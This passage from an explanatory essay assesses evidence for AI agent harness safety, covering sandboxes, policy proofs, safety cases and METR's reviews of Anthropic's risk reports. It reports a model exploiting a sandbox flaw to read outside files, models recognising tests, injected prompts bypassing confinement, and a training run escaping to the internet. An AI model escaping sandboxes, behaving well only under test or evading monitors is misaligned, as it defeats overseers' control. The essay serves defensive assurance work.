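These rates measure the models' tendency to go through an opening, not the strength of the sandbox. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise describes a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. The rate for Mythos 5.2 may also be low partly because the model tends to suspect it is being tested. A model's tendency to escape matters much less if the sandbox has no opening, so after a change of model, evidence that the sandbox is closed is worth more than evidence that the old model behaved well.

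A new model can find a flaw that earlier models missed. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low severity. The sandbox's earlier clean record came from models that had not found the flaw or had not used it.

The provider's safeguards are part of the configuration too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the old version in early tests, although Anthropic considers its safeguards equally strong. The difference may consist entirely of harmless requests that the old version blocked by mistake. But if a company's clean record depended partly on blocks that no longer happen, the record doesn't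 carry over to the new version.

### New harness code

A change can preserve some evidence and not the rest, as when Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine. The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs, so tests of that confinement remain relevant. But the original design also had the advantage that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox determines which commands are confined, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause it to run one unconfined. Because Cowork's loop now runs outside the virtual machine, an assessor has to check again whether anything can grant such an exception.

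Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs on the user's computer that provide some of the agent's tools, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Suppose the office agent's file reader were one of these servers. Before the move, the virtual machine would have limited it to the folders the user had shared. Afterwards, it could reach other files on the computer unless its own code or the boundary stopped it. A red team's failure to read those files under the old design would be no evidence about the new one.

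In a separate service that hosts agents for customers, Anthropic moved the harness out of the container that runs the agent's code so the harness could replace a crashed container. As with Cowork's loop, the aim was to keep the product working when something failed. A company that reassesses its harness only after a security announcement could miss changes like these.

Security fixes are changes too. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be, and that only a long period without failures restores confidence. The company should still install the fix at once, because attackers may already know about the old flaw, but it can't combine sessions from before and after the fix as if they came from the same system.

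### An edited policy

A proof that the boundary correctly enforces any policy still holds when the policy changes. It doesn't show that the new policy prevents the harm, but comparing the old and new policies automatically can save much of the work of checking that. AWS's analysis tool for Cedar translates both policies into mathematical formulas and determines which allows more.

AWS ran the tool on the edit that looked stricter but opened a bulk discount to more limited-edition orders. The tool labelled the discount rule "More permissive" and the unchanged refund rule "Equivalent". A reviewer can therefore keep the evidence about which refunds the policy allows and concentrate on the discounts. The tool can't determine whether the extra discounts are harmful or whether anyone intended them.

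Even a stricter policy can change what the agent does. AWS's gateway hides from the model any tool that the policy would always refuse. This prevents some bad requests, but it also lets an edit to the policy alter the model's prompt. If the office agent lost its web client, it might look for another way to contact the carrier. The company can be confident that the new policy allows nothing extra, but not that the agent will use the remaining permissions as it did before.

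### New tools and different users

A new tool leaves the old proof true but may create a route that the proof doesn't cover. The agent can also combine it with the existing tools. With three tools, the office agent can use one and then a different one in six ways, and a fourth tool raises that to twelve. Most of the vulnerabilities in the ChainFuzzer study needed more than one tool, so testing the new tool by itself is not enough.

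An existing tool can change too. Anthropic points out that a customer can keep a locally installed tool at a fixed version, but not one that somebody else operates remotely. Comparing policies may miss such a change. AWS generates the data format for its policies from the tools' descriptions, so the policy looks the same if the operator changes what a tool does but not its description. Anthropic sensibly advises customers to try unreviewed tools on fake data first, but the trial covers only the version they tried.

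A change of users leaves proofs and fuzzing results about the boundary intact, but it can invalidate any argument that depends on people's decisions. The same users' decisions can also change over time, as Claude Code's users approve more actions automatically with experience. Claude Code's typical user is a programmer who can read a shell command before approving it, but Claude Cowork's typical user often can't. Anthropic therefore holds that administrators should set a fixed boundary for Cowork instead of relying on approvals. If programmers approved the risky actions in most of a vendor's million clean sessions, that record is weak evidence about what will happen when the mail-order company's complaints staff are asked to approve the same commands.

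## How the four kinds of evidence combine in a safety argument

None of the four kinds of evidence can support the office agent's safety claim alone, so the company needs a safety case, a structured argument that combines them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

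A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument in between that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The office agent's top claim is that there is at most one leak in 100,000 tasks. The argument breaks this claim into the five sub-claims, each with its own evidence. Vendors can easily leave the argument out. If a vendor provides only a proof and a red-team score, the company can't tell whether they concern the same version of the product, or which sub-claim each one supports.

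Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. The people making the case must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. A test that a leaky harness would pass as easily as a sound one adds no support, even if repeated.

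Suppose a reviewer objects that the carrier's website accepts free text, so an allowed request could contain a customer's address. Fuzzing the policy engine can't resolve this objection, because such a request obeys the policy. The company could narrow the policy so that the web client can send the carrier only a parcel number. A proof or a fuzzer could then address the remaining doubt about whether the boundary enforces the new rule. The company could instead keep the free text and record the chance of a leak as a risk it accepts. Either way, a later reviewer can see what the company decided and why.

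*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) groups arguments that an advanced AI system would not cause a catastrophe by the reason they give: the system is unable to, control measures would stop it, or it is trustworthy even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the paper adds a fourth argument, which relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. A harness belongs to the control argument. Once a model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the inability argument no longer applies, but the control argument can still apply if the controls hold.

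*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on those models, which would leave out many harness vendors. But a vendor that claims its harness prevents harm still needs this kind of argument.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe anyway. Recording doubts can counter this, but only if somebody has time and incentive to raise them.

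### The office agent's evidence

The table shows what a good result from each kind of evidence would add to the office agent's safety case. "Establishes" means the result settles the sub-claim if the proof's assumptions hold. "Supports" means it makes the sub-claim more likely, and "silent" means the result could easily look the same if the sub-claim were false.

| Sub-claim | Soundness proof | Fuzzing | Red-teaming | Deployment record |
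|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adequacy | Silent: takes the policy as given | Silent: compares decisions with the policy | Supports, for the harms testers tried to cause | Supports weakly, because allowed leaks rarely raise an alarm |
| Complete mediation | Silent: assumes it | Supports weakly, if the test watches for effects outside the boundary | Supports, if testers look for ways around the boundary | Supports, for routes that ordinary work uses |
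| Correct enforcement | Establishes, for the modelled boundary | Supports strongly | Supports | Supports, for ordinary requests |
| Sound foundations | Silent: assumes them | Supports, for the software tested | Supports, if testers attack the sandbox | Supports, mainly against accidental faults |
| Deployment match | Silent, unless someone rechecks the installed version | Silent | Silent | Supports, for the version and users that produced it |

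Some of these entries depend on the example. For a longer policy, such as the 24 rules in the Tether experiments, a proof can provide evidence about policy adequacy by showing that the rules imply a few simpler properties. The office agent's policy is only three lines, so there is little to simplify.

Policy adequacy and deployment match have the least evidence. Proof and fuzzing, the two most systematic methods, both check the harness against a policy, so they can't show that the policy is wrong. A red team can look for allowed actions that leak data, but only for the leaks it thinks of. Deployment match has little evidence because people usually do the proofs, fuzzing and red-teaming before the company installs the product, or on a copy of it. Complete mediation is also hard to support, but engineers can at least list the known routes out of the system and test each one.

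Gathering more evidence of the same kinds would do little to fill these gaps. Somebody who knows what the carrier does with the data it receives should review the policy, and somebody should regularly compare the installed configuration with the one the assessors examined. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the Anthropic report of the same name, shows why the comparison has to be regular. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks and revised its past risk rating. If the gap concerned where the classifier ran, testing the classifier itself would not have revealed it.

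A change in the model can also make an adequate policy inadequate. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a game in which three AI agents choose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines which agent is eliminated. Chen varied only the rule and the model across 33,924 games with seven models. Eliminating the agent with the most resources was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated on average, but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% eliminated.

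The game is artificial, and the office agent works alone, so the mail-order company can't use these percentages to estimate its own risk. But they are a good reason not to assume that a rule chosen for one model will suit another. Chen therefore proposes approving a rule only for a stated context and set of models, and recording the residual risks and monitoring duties.

### When evidence multiplies

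The office agent's argument needs all five sub-claims to be true, so doubts about them add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the company estimates a 10% chance that its policy is inadequate, a 5% chance that some effect bypasses the boundary, a 2% chance of an enforcement error, a 2% chance of faulty foundations, and a 6% chance that the running system differs in an important way from the assessed one. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is then at most the sum, 25%, even if the doubts are related.

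A proof that reduced the doubt about enforcement to 0.2% would lower this limit only to 23.2%, while halving the doubt about the policy would lower it to 20%. A vendor that keeps improving its strongest evidence may therefore do little to strengthen the whole claim. These percentages describe the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the share of tasks that leak, since a harness with an inadequate policy might leak once a day or once a decade.

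Evidence for a single sub-claim can form a chain too. Cedar's theorems are about a Lean model, and its differential tests check whether the production code behaves like that model. Any doubt about that match is also doubt about whether the theorems apply to the production code, however certain the theorems are.

The strength of evidence from separate tests multiplies when each test could have exposed the same flaw and they would miss it for unrelated reasons. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its boundary has a hole, and that a red team would find an existing hole 80% of the time. If one team finds nothing, the chance of a hole falls to about 17%. If a second, equally good team with unrelated blind spots also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. But if the second team repeats the first team's attacks, the chance stays at about 17%.

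### Two safeguards that must both fail

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied when the risks of two safeguards can be multiplied, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*. Each channel is a system that can bring a machine to a safe state on its own, such as one of two separate shutdown systems for a nuclear reactor. Channel A is a conventional, complex system that probably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no relevant fault.

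Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly selected demand, which is an occasion when the machine needs to shut down. Let p_B be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is some demand it might meet in use on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby show that

P(both channels fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If B is perfect, the system can't fail. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so both channels fail exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers built it, so it doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Given p_A and p_B, A failing and B being imperfect are therefore independent events, and their probabilities multiply.

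Two ordinary failure rates can't simply be multiplied in this way. A demand that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other, so the probability that both fail may be far higher than the product of their failure rates.

As an invented example, suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then at most one in 100,000. This bound holds only if either channel can make the machine safe by itself, demands arrive as they did when the engineers estimated p_A, and p_B covers every demand B will meet in use.

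The result also treats p_A and p_B as known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and the same mistake can make both estimates wrong. For example, the developers of both channels may have worked from the same incorrect description of when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with another number, C, the chance that such a shared error makes both channels certain to fail. The bound becomes

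C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the case without a shared error. If C is only one in 1,000, the bound in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 990. The shared error then accounts for almost all of the risk, and making either channel better would hardly help.

An adaptive attacker's demands are not random. If the attacker finds a demand on which A fails and sends only that one, A's failure rate of one in 1,000 no longer offers any protection, and safety depends on the 99% chance that B is perfect. If B is imperfect and the attacker finds a demand that defeats both channels, the attack will succeed every time it is repeated.

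### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or false assumption defeats several safeguards at once. Several of the failures already described were of this kind. The monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 case relied on the model's own argument that its targets were simulated, and lean4lean had inherited the Lean kernel's flaw. In Claude Cowork, the false assumption that traffic to Anthropic's own service was safe defeated both the virtual machine and the network filter. A company would have been wrong to count each pair as two independent safeguards.

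A reviewer can look for common causes by asking, for each pair of safeguards, which single fact, if false, would defeat both. For the office agent, the boundary and the sandbox may run on the same operating system. If a language model screens the agent's tool calls, a complaint letter that misleads the agent may also mislead the screening model, especially if both are versions of the same model. The reviewer should record each shared fact as a doubt and look for evidence about that fact, because more tests of either safeguard would not resolve the doubt.

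### Three approaches to layering

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by how many hostile situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, and they classify red-teaming and sandboxing as empirical. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. The universal guarantee, which their own proofs provide, is the strongest.

This ranking is sound for actions that go through the modelled interface, but a red team is still needed alongside a proof because it can find a route that the model leaves out. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a proof for the boundary, a sandbox to limit the damage from bugs or bypasses beneath it, and red-teaming of all necessary components.

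Boundary proofs also don't cover harms that depend on what a message means, such as deception. Other researchers have developed statistical methods that limit how often a model's output breaks a rule, for instance by revealing personal information. Moon and Varshney leave a theorem combining such a limit with their own guarantee to future work. For now, a company that uses both must make its own argument for how the two results fit together.

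In Claude Code, Anthropic combines a sandbox, which restricts what a bad action can reach, with an auto-mode classifier, which makes bad actions less frequent. This is sensible because an action the classifier misses can still do only what the sandbox allows. But a company would need to know how likely the classifier is to miss an action and how likely the sandbox is to fail to contain it, and these probabilities may be related. An action unusual enough to fool the classifier may also be one that the sandbox's designers did not foresee.

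Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies proof to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill comes with a list of the capabilities it may use. Metere's method checks the scripts without running them, restricts the agent's tool calls to the listed capabilities, and searches for sequences of calls that would break the rules. Metere calls benchmarks that test agents with attacks "tests, not proofs" and recommends using both, proofs to show that a skill stays within its list and benchmarks to show that the defence works against realistic attacks.

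Metere gives the example of a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. It listed two capabilities, but the analysis found that its script also wrote files to a cache. The operator could change the script or extend the list. With the longer list, the skill passed every check, including a search of all sessions of up to 100 calls. The proof exposed a real discrepancy, but a person had to decide that the extra capability was acceptable.

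After a skill passes, the runtime stops asking people to approve its listed irreversible actions. This makes the agent more useful. But the proof shows only that the skill stays within the list, while a person approving an action might notice that a listed action was harmful. The proof has therefore replaced a safeguard that covered a different sub-claim. A company that uses a proof to justify fewer approvals should first check what else protects it against a bad policy.

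The theorem also depends on an analysis that detects every effect of a script. The default software searches for text patterns, so the guarantee holds only if those patterns catch every effect. Metere allows operators to substitute stronger analysis tools, and notes that skills could run behind a policy engine such as Cedar. Cedar's developers proved properties of the engine that makes the decisions, whereas Metere assumes that the runtime is correct.

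### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers and outside reviewers already make judgments from this kind of mixed evidence, though about whole models and much larger harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. That month, Anthropic raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low".

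One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

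The conclusion is therefore stronger than any one of the four lines of evidence behind it. That is legitimate if the lines would fail for different reasons, as with the two red teams. But if a model behaves well because it recognises tests, the alignment tests could be misleading, and so could the experience with earlier models if it came from similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this kind of misalignment existed.

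Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

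These findings are compatible, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is weak. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability and was not persuaded by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. Its agreement therefore applies only to the models it reviewed, which were those as of July, and Anthropic released new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. A company can't cite the "low" rating as evidence for Anthropic's safeguards, much less for a harness that another vendor built.

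Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. If the assessment would have produced the answer "low" even when the risk was higher, that answer is weak evidence that the risk was low.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several sub-claims weak and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the alignment results. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

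A few clean weeks are useful evidence against frequent or obvious sabotage, and they partly made up for the doubtful tests. They are much weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe because, by the rule of three, only a very long clean record can support a claim that the rate is very low. A model that misbehaves only when it sees an unusual opportunity could also behave well for weeks.

### OpenAI's safety cases

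OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, during the pause that followed its second escape. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which it acknowledges makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

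The training run that reached the internet on 20 September already had a safety case, but its automatic shutdown failed. If a reviewer had recorded a doubt about the shutdown and OpenAI had responded by testing it realistically, the company might have found the fault before the shutdown was needed, though the safety case would have helped only by prompting that test.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The safeguards differ at each stage: during research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain the model. For internal use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by the public. Evidence that a sandbox contained the model during research adds little to the case for releasing it,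 because the released model will run in other people's harnesses.

### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders can judge a safety case only if they can see the evidence behind it. METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change before publication.

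METR has since gained much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic compares this to bank regulators keeping examiners inside the largest banks. It can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it considers them justified. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, including by holding no shares in the company they assess.

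More access has not always given the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated reason was to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

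In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two assessors can thus agree on a rating and still disagree about a fact that should trigger extra precautions, and a reader who sees only the rating would miss the disagreement.

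OpenAI began a similar programme in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. They work on site within an agreed scope, under rules about conflicts of interest and disputes. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scope matters to anyone who relies on the results, because an assessor who examined the monitoring may have learned little about the sandbox.

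Access alone doesn't give evaluators a reliable way to test safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

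The security field seems to agree that much of this work remains to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field most needs, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh, and formal verification of security properties ninth. Some of its authors work for companies that sell audits or tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

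Cotra's criticism applies less to a harness than to a whole model, because an outsider can use a repeatable test to check whether a boundary blocks a forbidden upload, while nobody can yet determine a powerful model's goals. The mail-order company will never have METR's access, but it can ask the vendor for the assessor's full report and run some of the enforcement tests itself. It should also ask which configuration the assessor examined, what the vendor withheld or removed, and whether the conclusion depended on that material.
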